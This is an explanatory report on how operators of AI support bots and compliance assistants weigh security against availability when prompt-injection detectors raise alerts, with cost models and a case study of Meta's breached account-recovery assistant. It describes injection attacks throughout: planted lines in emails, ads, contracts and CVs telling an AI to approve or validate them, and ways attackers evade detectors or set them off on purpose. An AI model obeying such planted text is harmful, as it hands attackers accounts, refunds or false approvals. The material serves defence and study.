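# Availability and security in customer support bots and compliance review assistants under elevated risk

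## Support bots, compliance assistants and the ways to respond to risk

A customer support bot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and often acts on their accounts. A compliance assistant is a program that checks documents against laws, standards or a company's own policies. Both now commonly run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one word fragment (a token) after another. Both also read text written by outsiders, who can use it to try to steer the program's behavior. The company that operates the assistant wants security, meaning that attacks do no harm, and availability, meaning that people get the service when they need it. These goals conflict whenever something looks like an attack and nobody can yet tell whether it is one.

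Suppose a customer who has waited three weeks for a refund pastes the retailer's last e-mail into the support chat, and the e-mail includes the line "please disregard our earlier instructions". A detector in front of the bot flags her message as a possible attack because attackers use similar wording. If the operator lets the message through, it may pay a thief. If it ends the chat, a customer who did nothing wrong loses her place and probably phones instead. The operator could also keep the chat open but remove the bot's ability to make payments, or pass the conversation to a clerk. It has to choose before it knows whether the message is an attack, usually in software and within seconds.

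### How the two assistants work

When a message reaches a support bot, the software combines it with the operator's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and sends the result to the model as a single text, called the prompt. If the answer depends on the company's own information, the software searches for that information first. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) describes the steps of this search. The software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds stored passages with similar numbers, and pastes them into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then reply or call a tool, a function that can, for example, look up an order, issue a refund or reset a password. The software adds the tool's result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

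The obvious attacker is the customer, or somebody posing as the customer. Prompt injection is text that an assistant wrongly follows as an instruction. A user can inject it directly by typing it into the chat, and someone who never opens the chat can inject it indirectly by hiding it in an e-mail, a support ticket or a web page that the bot will read later. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds two other kinds of attacker, suppliers who tamper with a connected component and insiders with access to the settings. It also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. Some attackers may only want free computing. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French press report, mentions outsiders who got customer-service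 bots to write program code.

The harm from a successful attack depends mostly on which tools the bot has. A bot with no tools can give a false or embarrassing answer. One with a refund tool can lose money, and one with a password tool can give an attacker access to a customer's account. When the bot stops, the harm falls on customers with ordinary requests, especially those locked out of their accounts, and on the staff who have to handle the backlog.

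A compliance assistant starts from rules. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes one for financial institutions. It stores regulations as searchable passages and as a network of 12,847 linked provisions. It extracts each obligation from the regulatory text, recording who must do what and under which condition, then scores how well the obligation matches the clauses of the institution's internal policies. If the best match scores below a threshold (0.45 in live use), a language model classifies the obligation as met, partly met or unmet and writes a report with citations. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) turn regulations into control questions and look for the answers in a company's documentation, including cases where the company complies only through a supplier such as a cloud provider. They tried their system inside a Big Four professional services firm.

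In compliance review, the most likely attacker is the person who wrote the document being reviewed. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, study contract review, where the other side drafts the text and may well want to influence how a machine reads it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats a grant applicant's submission in the same way. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a real attempt in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained hidden text telling any AI reviewer that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad checker.

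A fooled compliance assistant does harm by giving a wrong verdict, which it can do without any tools. Taking tools away therefore helps an operator less here than with a support bot, because the verdict is also the output that makes the assistant useful. Stopping the assistant does harm too, though less visibly than stopping a support bot. Guo and colleagues, who built one such system, report that analysts at a financial institution worked 3.1 times as efficiently over a four-month trial covering 9,847 regulatory updates. If even half that gain is real, the same analysts could not keep up by hand, and honest suppliers and applicants would have to wait.

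### Risk signals and their four levels

A risk signal is any evidence that a request, document, session or component may be hostile or compromised. Elevated risk means that such signals make an attack more likely than usual without proving one. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, as a label on particular features, such as network access for a coding assistant. Many signals come from a guardrail, which is a filter or second model that checks an assistant's inputs, outputs or planned actions. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests or documents that it flags. Heimann and colleagues measured rates from 0 to 92% across eleven detectors on one set of contracts.

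A request-level signal is a score on a single message or a single suspicious tool call, as in the kettle example, while a session-level signal builds up over a conversation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack at an early stage. Nine failed refund calls in a row from the same chat are therefore stronger evidence of an attack than a single failure.

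A document signal stays attached to a file. Heimann and colleagues split each contract into pieces (512 tokens for most detectors) and flagged the whole contract if any piece scored above the threshold. One odd clause can therefore hold up a long agreement. If the file is in a shared store, the signal is also relevant to every later user whose question retrieves the file.

A service signal concerns all users at once, such as news of a breach at a connected supplier or an unusual jump in flags across many users. Ramakrishnan and Balaji recommend investigating such a jump as a possible attack in progress. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends combining measurements from every stage of an assistant's work into one health state that triggers an automatic reduction in service. The guidance is about faults and overload, and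 it applies to attacks only in part, because an attacker who learns that a burst of flags reduces the service can produce one. Unit 42 already lists web pages designed to trigger an assistant's safety filters so that it refuses to process them.

### From logging to switching off

An operator can answer a risk signal in roughly seven ways, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | Support bot | Compliance assistant |
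|---|---|---|
| Allow and log | Pays the refund and stores the flagged message for later review | Completes the check and records the suspicious clause |
| Warn or ask for confirmation | Sends a code to the account holder's phone before changing an address | Shows a reviewer the clause and asks whether to go on |
| Remove tools | Explains the returns policy but cannot pay or change an account | Reports its findings but cannot enter an approval or open links |
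| Use a more restricted model | Chooses among answers that staff wrote in advance | Sets the rule beside the relevant passage and gives no verdict |
| Hand over to a person | A clerk takes over the chat | A lawyer reads the contract |
| End the session | Closes this customer's chat | Drops the document and returns it unreviewed |
| Switch the service off | Leaves every customer with the phone line | Leaves every document for manual review |

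Blocking covers the last two rows, and also the refusal of a single request.

Confirmation works only if the right person is asked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check that runs when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The software either shows the user the data and asks for consent, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way. The user is the likely victim in that setting, but in a support chat the user may be a thief who will confirm the request, so the bot has to ask the account holder through contact details already on file.

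Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, is an example of removing tools. It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and limits or turns off file downloads, connected services and several other features, while the chat keeps running. Workplace administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available. Lockdown Mode shows that a reduced service can be a usable product, but because a person chooses to turn it on, it doesn't show when a detector should be allowed to impose one.

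Handing over depends on human fallback, the staff who can take on the assistant's work when it is restricted or unavailable. If nobody is on shift, a handover only ends the chat. Switching off can be slow. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He was discussing network intrusions, but a bot with a refund tool can issue many refunds in that time. In Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026), Najyb Al Maskari, an Abu Dhabi government cybersecurity official, names shutdown as one layer of defence alongside oversight, auditing and guardrails.

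The table's order of severity holds when each step affects only one customer. Ending a session cuts off one person's conversation, whereas removing the refund tool from the whole service, which the table ranks as milder, inconveniences everyone who is owed money. A sensible starting rule is to limit the response to the customers or requests that the signal concerns. The flag on the kettle message might justify holding that one refund, but it would not justify holding everyone's.

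### Broken checks and reduced service

Detectors also time out and crash, leaving the operator with no score. The system can then fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them. Failing open helps an attacker who wants to get past the detector, while failing closed helps one who wants to cause an outage.

Graceful degradation means continuing with a reduced service, for example without certain tools, instead of stopping. A system can do this in response to a risk signal or a broken check. Ramakrishnan and Balaji use the term more narrowly, for telling users that the software filtered some content and letting them rephrase the question.

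Guo and colleagues measured how much performance their system loses in one reduced mode. New regulations can wait up to 18 hours before the system adds them to its network of provisions, and until then it searches by text similarity alone. In tests without the network, the F1 score for detecting gaps, which balances missed gaps against false alarms on a scale to 100, fell from 87.7 to 83.1. The delay comes from a nightly update rather than an attack, but an operator planning for attacks needs the same kind of measurement. For assistants that answer questions, the relevant measures are clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when no attack is present, and the refusal rate, the share the assistant declines to answer. A restricted assistant can look very safe in attack tests simply because it declines most questions.

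### Why prompt injection persists

Most of these choices exist because no filter can currently catch every injected instruction. David C explains why by comparing the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem with queries that always keep typed text separate from commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's rules, the customer's message and the contract clause all as tokens from which it predicts the next one. A job applicant can therefore hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply. David C thinks such attacks may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

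AI companies have said much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of the software-security foundation OWASP still described it as an "unresolved problem".

Filters do help, and the way they work shows where they give out. Ramakrishnan and Balaji score each retrieved passage *p* like this:

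$$\text{score}(p) = \alpha \, d_{\min}(e_p, R) - \beta \, d_{\min}(e_p, A)$$

Here *e<sub>p</sub>* is the list of numbers representing the passage, *R* is a set of harmless passages, *A* is a set of known attacks, and *d<sub>min</sub>* is the distance to the nearest member of a set. The weights α and β set how much each distance counts. A passage far from anything harmless and close to a known attack gets a high score. This filter, together with a search for telltale phrases, cut the share of successful attacks from 73.2% to 41.0%, and two further layers of defence reduced it to 8.7%. The models tested date from 2023, so the absolute rates mean little now. A more durable finding is that filtering cut the success of crude attacks by 78% but of sophisticated ones by only 42%. This difference is expected from the formula, because an attack written to resemble ordinary content is close to *R*,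 which lowers its score.

OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In one example from 2025, an ordinary-looking e-mail about staff restructuring worked in half of the tests. Detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, and the context that would expose it is often missing.

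Heimann and colleagues at the company Ivo AI provide the best evidence on the other side. They had one general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen contracts and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, recheck those it flagged. The two models together raised no false alarms on the company's own contracts and caught 90% of the planted instructions, far more than any specialised detector. This is a strong argument for better filters, but they don't solve the problem, because one hostile contract in ten still gets through. The planted text also came from a fixed set of templates, whereas a real attacker can rewrite the text after every failure.

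Both David C and OpenAI therefore focus on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. OpenAI's model is the human support agent, whose employer expects customers to mislead the agent now and then and caps refunds to limit the loss. David C cites a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A support bot can still do its job under this rule, because a customer may see her own order and nobody else's. The rule is more restrictive in contract review. The other side has no right to approve its own contract, so an assistant that has just read the contract should not be able to approve it either, and a person has to do it.

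## What blocking on every risk signal costs

The simplest way to use a detector is to block everything it flags. Whether that makes sense depends on what share of the flagged conversations are attacks. This share is usually much smaller than one would expect from the detector's accuracy.

Suppose a retailer's support bot handles 10,000 conversations a day, and one in a thousand is an attack. That makes 10 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations, so about 8% of its alerts would be correct. If the bot ended every flagged chat, it would turn away about 11 customers for each attacker it stopped.

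### Why most alerts are false

The retailer's detector is not a bad one. It flags 90% of attacks and only 1% of harmless conversations, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. But the odds start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 90 brings them only to about 9 to 100. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the chance *p* that an alert is real is

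$$p = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) uses the same rates for fraud by faked video and voice calls. If attacks are ten times rarer, at one in 10,000, only 0.9% of alerts are right. If the attack rate is unchanged but the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, about 47% are right. For the retailer, cutting false alarms therefore raises the share of correct alerts far more than catching the last tenth of attacks, which would raise it only from 8% to 9%.

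A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic for ordinary messages. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates from 0.1% to 2.2% for four detectors on one set of harmless prompts. The rate can be much higher for messages that touch on security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did very well on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics, taken from public collections. In a simpler model whose word weights they could inspect, "disregard" and "instructions" were among the words that raised the score. Both words appear in the harmless e-mail that the customer waiting for her refund pasted into the chat. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to provoke false alarms, so the 31% figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday traffic. The result suggests, though, that false alarms will fall mostly on certain customers, such as those who write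 in to report a suspicious e-mail.

The accuracy of the same detector's alerts depends heavily on how common attacks are. 89% of its alerts are right when one message in ten is an attack, but only 7% are right when one message in a thousand is.

Detectors that examine what an assistant did with its tools have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested one on recorded sessions and calculated that, with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. Published tests rarely show this. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

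An operator also needs to know whether a false-positive rate is per message or per conversation. If the retailer's detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations would contain at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports both the share of single tool results that a detector flags and the share of whole tasks with at least one flag. A retailer that ends the chat at the first flag should look at the rate per conversation.

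### The costs of allowing, blocking and degrading

That most alerts are false does not yet mean that blocking is wrong, since one successful attack may do more harm than eleven lost chats. The retailer has to compare costs. Suppose it can let a flagged conversation carry on as normal, block it, or continue with a reduced service in which the bot answers questions but cannot pay refunds. Let *L* be the harm of a successful attack, *B* the cost of blocking a real customer, *d* the cost to that customer of the reduced service, and *r* the share of the harm that the reduced service still permits. The expected cost of each flagged conversation is then

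$$\text{allow: } pL \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)B \qquad \text{degrade: } prL + (1-p)d$$

Allowing a request does harm only when the alert is real, and blocking it does harm only when the alert is false. Degrading service does some harm in both cases, though usually less.

With only the first two options, blocking is cheaper when (1−*p*)*B* is less than *pL*, which means when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

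The standard way to set a threshold for acting on an alert is to compare the cost of a missed attack with the cost of a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to the alerts sent to a company's security staff. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alert deserves attention once the probability that it is real passes 9.1%. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use the same rule to screen documents and write the threshold as 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If blocking a customer costs the retailer 10 euros and an attack costs 500, the threshold is about 2%. A retailer that could only allow or block should therefore block at 8%, even though eleven in twelve of those alerts are false.

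The third option changes this. Degrading is cheaper than both allowing and blocking when the odds that the alert is real lie between two limits:

$$\frac{d}{(1-r)L} < \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{B-d}{rL}$$

Below the lower limit it is better to allow, and above the upper one it is better to block. There is room between them only if

$$\frac{d}{B} + r < 1$$

A reduced service can be the best choice only if the share of the blocking cost it still imposes on a harmless customer, plus the share of the harm it still lets through, is less than one. This condition depends on the service's design, not on *L*, the harm an attack does. If the condition is met, *L* determines whether the reduced service is the best choice for a particular alert.

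Suppose *B* is 10 euros, *d* is 2 and *r* is 0.05. The sum is 0.25, well below one. For an alert that is right 8% of the time, the expected costs in euros are as follows.

| Harm of a successful attack | Allow | Block | Degrade | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 1.9 | Allow |
| 500 | 41.3 | 9.2 | 3.9 | Degrade |
| 10,000 | 826 | 9.2 | 43.2 | Block |

Degrading costs the least when the harm per attack, *L*, is between about 23 and 1,780 euros. At 500 euros, blocking all 109 flagged conversations costs the retailer about 1,000 euros a day, while degrading them costs about 425. A cap on refunds would reduce *L*. If it limited the harm to 20 euros per attack, the retailer could leave the flagged conversations alone.

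The idea of a middle option with its own assigned loss is much older than chatbots. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) credits Chow with the first rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. In an example from the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026), a bank loses 100 on a bad loan and 30 on turning away a good applicant, while a review costs 5 or 10. The bank should approve only applicants who are at least 94.7% likely to repay, reject those at 28.6% or less, and review everyone else. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies such a rule to robots that receive ambiguous instructions, and points out that the confidence estimate describes the model while the table of losses describes what the operator cares about. That is a good reason to keep the two separate, so that a retailer can raise *L* after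 a fraud without retraining its detector.

The condition is harder to meet for a compliance assistant, because the verdict is both the useful output and the attacker's target. Removing only the tools leaves *r* close to one, while withholding the verdict brings *d* close to *B*. For example, if *r* were 0.9 and *d*/*B* were 0.2, they would add up to 1.1, and the reduced service would not be the best choice at any level of harm. A restricted mode for document review needs to keep a useful function that the document's author can't easily corrupt, such as the search for the relevant rule.

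Shire and Kim note that a person can sometimes get round a model's refusal by rephrasing, but a message blocked at the gateway never reaches the model, so *B* should include the phone call or lost sale that follows. The formulas also cover only flagged conversations, but the check itself delays everyone, including the 9,990 harmless customers each day, whatever the retailer does with its alerts. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) measured delay alongside missed attacks and false alarms. The slowest guardrails it tested, language models told to reason step by step, took more than eight seconds per query, while the fastest took less than a tenth of a second. The models are old now, and the team works for Enkrypt AI, whose own fast products did well in the comparison.

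### When attacks become more common

If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of the retailer's conversations, perhaps because a trick for getting refunds has spread online, there will be 100 attacks a day. The detector will catch 90 of them and also flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. About 48% of its alerts will then be correct, even though the detector hasn't changed.

When nearly half of flags are real and each attack does 500 euros of harm, blocking is the best response to a flag. It costs about 5 euros per flagged conversation, against 13 for degrading the service and 238 for allowing the conversation. Degrading still lets through 5% of the harm, which was tolerable when only one flag in twelve was real but is now too much. In this example, blocking becomes cheaper than degrading when *p*, the probability that a flag is real, passes 24%, or when roughly one conversation in 280 is an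 attack.

Switching the bot off would block all 9,900 harmless customers and cost the retailer about 99,000 euros in lost service, while the 10 attacks the detector misses do only about 5,000 euros of harm. For the conversations that nobody flagged, switching off beats carrying on only if each attack does almost 10,000 euros of harm. Even then, removing the refund tool for everyone is cheaper. That becomes worthwhile at about 2,100 euros per attack and stays cheaper than switching off until the harm reaches about 157,000 euros per attack. These two thresholds depend heavily on how much harm attackers can still do without the refund tool. If they can do the same damage, removing it achieves nothing and is never the cheapest option.

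A retailer can also raise *p* by choosing which conversations to check. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting some checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If all 10 daily attacks in the quieter period are among 500 conversations that ask for a refund, a detector that runs only on those 500 raises about 14 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. At 65%, blocking is the right response to an alert when the harm is 500 euros, and it affects only about five harmless customers a day instead of 100. The 1% false-positive rate is optimistic here, since honest refund requests resemble fraudulent ones more than questions about opening hours do. But even at 3%, more than a third of the alerts would be real.

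### Harms without a price

This analysis assumes that *L* is a sum of money, which works for refunds. But a bot with access to accounts can also reveal a customer's home address to someone she is hiding from, and no later payment undoes that. Averages are also a poor guide because a retailer can absorb a predictable loss of 500 euros every day more easily than a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a ruinous loss, even if the expected costs are equal.

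Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to handle such harms. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, and it scores the whole system around a model, including the rules for when to check an answer or call a person. The first step is to divide possible failures into two groups. Failures with a defensible price, such as a refund paid in error, go into an expected cost per request:

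$$C = C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k$$

The first three terms are the costs of running the model, of repeated attempts and of human review. In the sum, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of failure type *k* and *L<sub>k</sub>* the damage it does. The system's score is

$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda C$$

where *U* is the value of the requests it completes correctly and λ converts costs into the same units. Failures that have no defensible price stay out of the sum. Each gets a ceiling on its probability, *p<sub>k</sub>* ≤ ε<sub>k</sub>, and there are further limits on delay, exposure of private data and computing resources. Only systems that stay within every limit compete on score, so a cheaper service can't make up for an extra disclosure of somebody's address.

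Such a ceiling can change which response the retailer should choose. Suppose the attackers want addresses, and *r* = 0.05 means that one attack in twenty still succeeds against the reduced service. In 100,000 conversations there are 100 attacks, of which the detector misses 10. Blocking every flagged conversation leaves those 10 successful attacks. Degrading service instead leaves 14.5, because 5% of the 90 flagged attacks also succeed. If the ceiling is 12, the retailer must block, even if degrading came out better in the earlier calculation. If the ceiling is 5, neither response is enough, because the missed attacks alone exceed it. The retailer then needs a better detector, or it has to remove address lookup even from conversations that the detector doesn't flag.

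Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost can favor a system that completes few requests, which matters for any bot that blocks a lot. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests at a cost of $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The ratio of value to cost is 20 for the first and 9 for the second, so it favors the system that fails four customers in five. Subtracting cost gives net values of $0.19 and $0.80 per request, which correctly ranks the second system higher.

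The framework leaves the hardest decisions, such as where to set the ceilings, to people. Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator shouldn't set them alone, because higher ceilings make its own product look acceptable. They want the ceilings to hold for each affected group as well as on average. They also count harm to customers and third parties, not just the operator's losses, and observe that when a system declines to answer, the user is left with the unfinished work. A retailer that counts only lost sales will therefore set *B* too low for a locked-out customer who has nowhere else to go.

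Their argument about refunds is less convincing. They say a mistaken refund should be counted only by its net harm, since the money went to someone else rather than being destroyed. That seems right when an honest customer is paid twice, but in a case of theft, few people would subtract the thief's gain from the victim's loss.

RADE is a conceptual proposal that Abbas and colleagues did not test on a running system. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) tests a method with a similar structure. Its guardrail is a general-purpose model with written instructions to allow or block each message. The method generates many versions of the instructions and keeps only those shown, with a chosen level of confidence, to miss no more than a set share of attacks. It then picks the one that lets the most harmless traffic through. On four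 datasets, the chosen guardrails stayed within the limit in later tests, and they let more harmless messages through when the limit was looser. If no version passes, the method returns nothing, which is better than returning an unsafe guardrail but leaves the operator without one.

Under the statistical bound that Jawad and colleagues use, it takes 299 sample attacks to show with 95% confidence that a single guardrail misses at most 1% of attacks, even if the guardrail catches every attack in the sample. At 10 attacks a day, the invented retailer would need a month to collect that many, and it would have to identify them all correctly. The guarantee covers only future attacks drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

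### Unknown probabilities and changing attacks

In practice the retailer doesn't know *p*, because it depends on how common attacks are, and Ho and colleagues say such rates are rarely known precisely. The retailer could use the detector's score instead, but that score may not be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 8% happen 8% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves, for the related choice between acting and asking a person, that a single threshold minimizes expected loss if the probabilities are calibrated. When the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the expected loss rises with the size of the error.

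Detector scores are often poor estimates of the probability of an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines attacks to which a detector gives a low probability, so that the software using the score treats it as strong evidence of safety. Detectors also give high scores to harmless prompts, and rescaling may not correct this. When Shire and Kim rescaled their detector's scores, the probabilities became more accurate overall, but the detector still flagged the same 38% of the full set of harmless stress-test prompts. Many of those prompts had scores above 0.9, and no rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can separate them from real attacks. Kumar and Sahaym found that a threshold derived from costs changed no decision in 12 of 26 test settings. When nearly all scores are close to zero or one, moving the threshold between them changes few or no decisions.

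Uncertainty about *p* is also the best argument for graceful degradation. If an attack causes 500 euros of harm, the retailer's reduced service is the cheapest response whenever *p* is between 0.4% and 24%. With this detector, that corresponds to attack rates from about one in 21,000 conversations to one in 280. A retailer that estimates one attack per thousand conversations would still be right to degrade if the true rate were three times higher or lower. Even if attacks reached 1% before the retailer noticed, the mistake would be affordable, because degrading the flagged conversations would cost about 2,450 euros a day, compared with 990 for blocking them and 45,000 for letting them through.

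Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, because they can learn to avoid the detector, and thresholds that worked on old attacks can fail on new ones. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 10%, the retailer sees about 101 alerts a day instead of 109, and would hardly notice. Degrading is still the right response to those alerts, but nine attacks a day pass unflagged and cost the retailer 4,500 euros, far more than it could save by handling the flagged conversations differently. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested its detector against attackers who adapt.

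Retraining a detector on the new attacks can restore its catch rate, but it can also cause many more false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a detector retrained this way stopped every attack of the new kind against two types of web-browsing agent. Its false-alarm rate on harmless pages with similar pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. These pages were chosen to resemble the attacks, so a support bot would probably see a smaller rise. But if the retailer's rate reached 38.9%, it would get almost 3,900 alerts a day for 10 attacks, far more than a support team could check by hand. Only 0.26% of the alerts would be real. At 500 euros of harm per attack, that is too few to justify even the reduced service, so ignoring the alerts would cost the retailer least.

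Attackers can also learn that a flag removes the refund tool and look for something valuable that the reduced service still does, such as revealing an order history, and *r* then rises. In the original example, with attacks at 0.1% and 500 euros of harm, degrading is better than blocking only while *r* is below about 18%. The retailer chose 5% when it designed the reduced mode, and it has to keep attacking that mode itself to check whether the figure still holds. Attackers can exploit blocking too, by setting off the detector on purpose. Kumar and Sahaym include getting harmless documents blocked among an attacker's possible goals.

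## Two breached support chatbots: Meta's account assistant and Salesloft's Drift

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by sending Meta's AI support tool a kind of request that honest users also make. In 2025, an intruder had used the connections of Drift, a website chatbot, to steal data from hundreds of companies without needing to chat with it. A detector that scores incoming messages would have helped little in either case. In response, Meta turned off one account-recovery tool and left its other AI support running. Salesloft, which owns Drift, took the whole chatbot offline for eleven days.

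### The missing identity check at Meta

People who lose access to an Instagram or Facebook account have long struggled to reach anyone at Meta. *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, a notice from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes a letter urging the company to review how it protects accounts. Users who got no help from Meta had been turning to their state's attorney general. Recovering a locked account can take several weeks, according to a blog that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes.

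In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that is available at any hour and usually responds in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). It can report a scam, explain why Meta took down a post, change privacy and profile settings, and reset a password. Meta offered these actions on Facebook first and planned to add them on Instagram. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, initially in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

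Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, identifies the tool that failed as High Touch Support, which was for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. It should have rejected the request if the address they gave didn't match the one on the account, but a bug kept this check from working properly, and the tool sent links to addresses unconnected to the account. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

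According to Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the real owners. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report from internal Meta documents that about 34,000 accounts were affected, and that attackers got into 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have kept attackers out of the other 14,000 or so, though the documents as reported don't explain the difference.

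The attackers could see phone numbers, birth dates and private messages in the accounts they entered, but Meta doesn't know what they looked at. Press reports also link the tool to the takeover of the Obama White House's dormant account. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), Meta confirmed the takeover but didn't explain how it happened.

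Security experts told Reuters that the breach was prompt injection (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone blamed failed back-end checks and said the AI agent was not the cause. The letter supports Stone on the point that matters most for the repair. If the address check had worked, even a completely fooled assistant could only have sent the link to the account's owner. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The product was still at fault, because Meta connected the assistant to a reset function without making sure that the check worked.

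Following the privilege rule that David C cites would have prevented the breach. Someone who has not logged in or proved their identity has no right to change an account, so the assistant talking to them shouldn't be able to change it either. Filtering the wording of requests can't replace this rule, because a locked-out owner and a thief can send the same request.

A strict check that sends reset links only to the address on file locks out honest users who have lost their old e-mail address along with their password. The blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost address among the common recovery requests that Meta's assistant was meant to handle. Locked-out users need another way to prove their identity, or a member of staff who can look at their case. Meta had introduced the assistant because it had too few such staff, which made a looser check attractive.

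The breach lasted 44 days before Meta discovered it. Counting the reset links sent to addresses not on file could have revealed it much earlier, because a correctly working system sends none and a single one would have been evidence of a fault. This check would produce almost no false alarms, unlike a detector that relies on a message's wording. Meta's March announcement describes another of its AI systems that stopped an account takeover after it detected a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Many of the Instagram takeovers must have looked similar.

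### What Meta switched off and what it kept

On the day it discovered the breach, Meta disabled the recovery tool, removed the faulty code from the live service and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It then locked all potentially affected accounts until their owners authenticated. In the letter, it promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool.

According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, Meta decided to leave all its products running and pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", which is probably the same service as High Touch Support or overlaps with it. Users could still ask Meta's AI support about a removed post or report a scam. Pausing only the part that had caused the damage is an example of graceful degradation across a whole product, and it affected most users very little.

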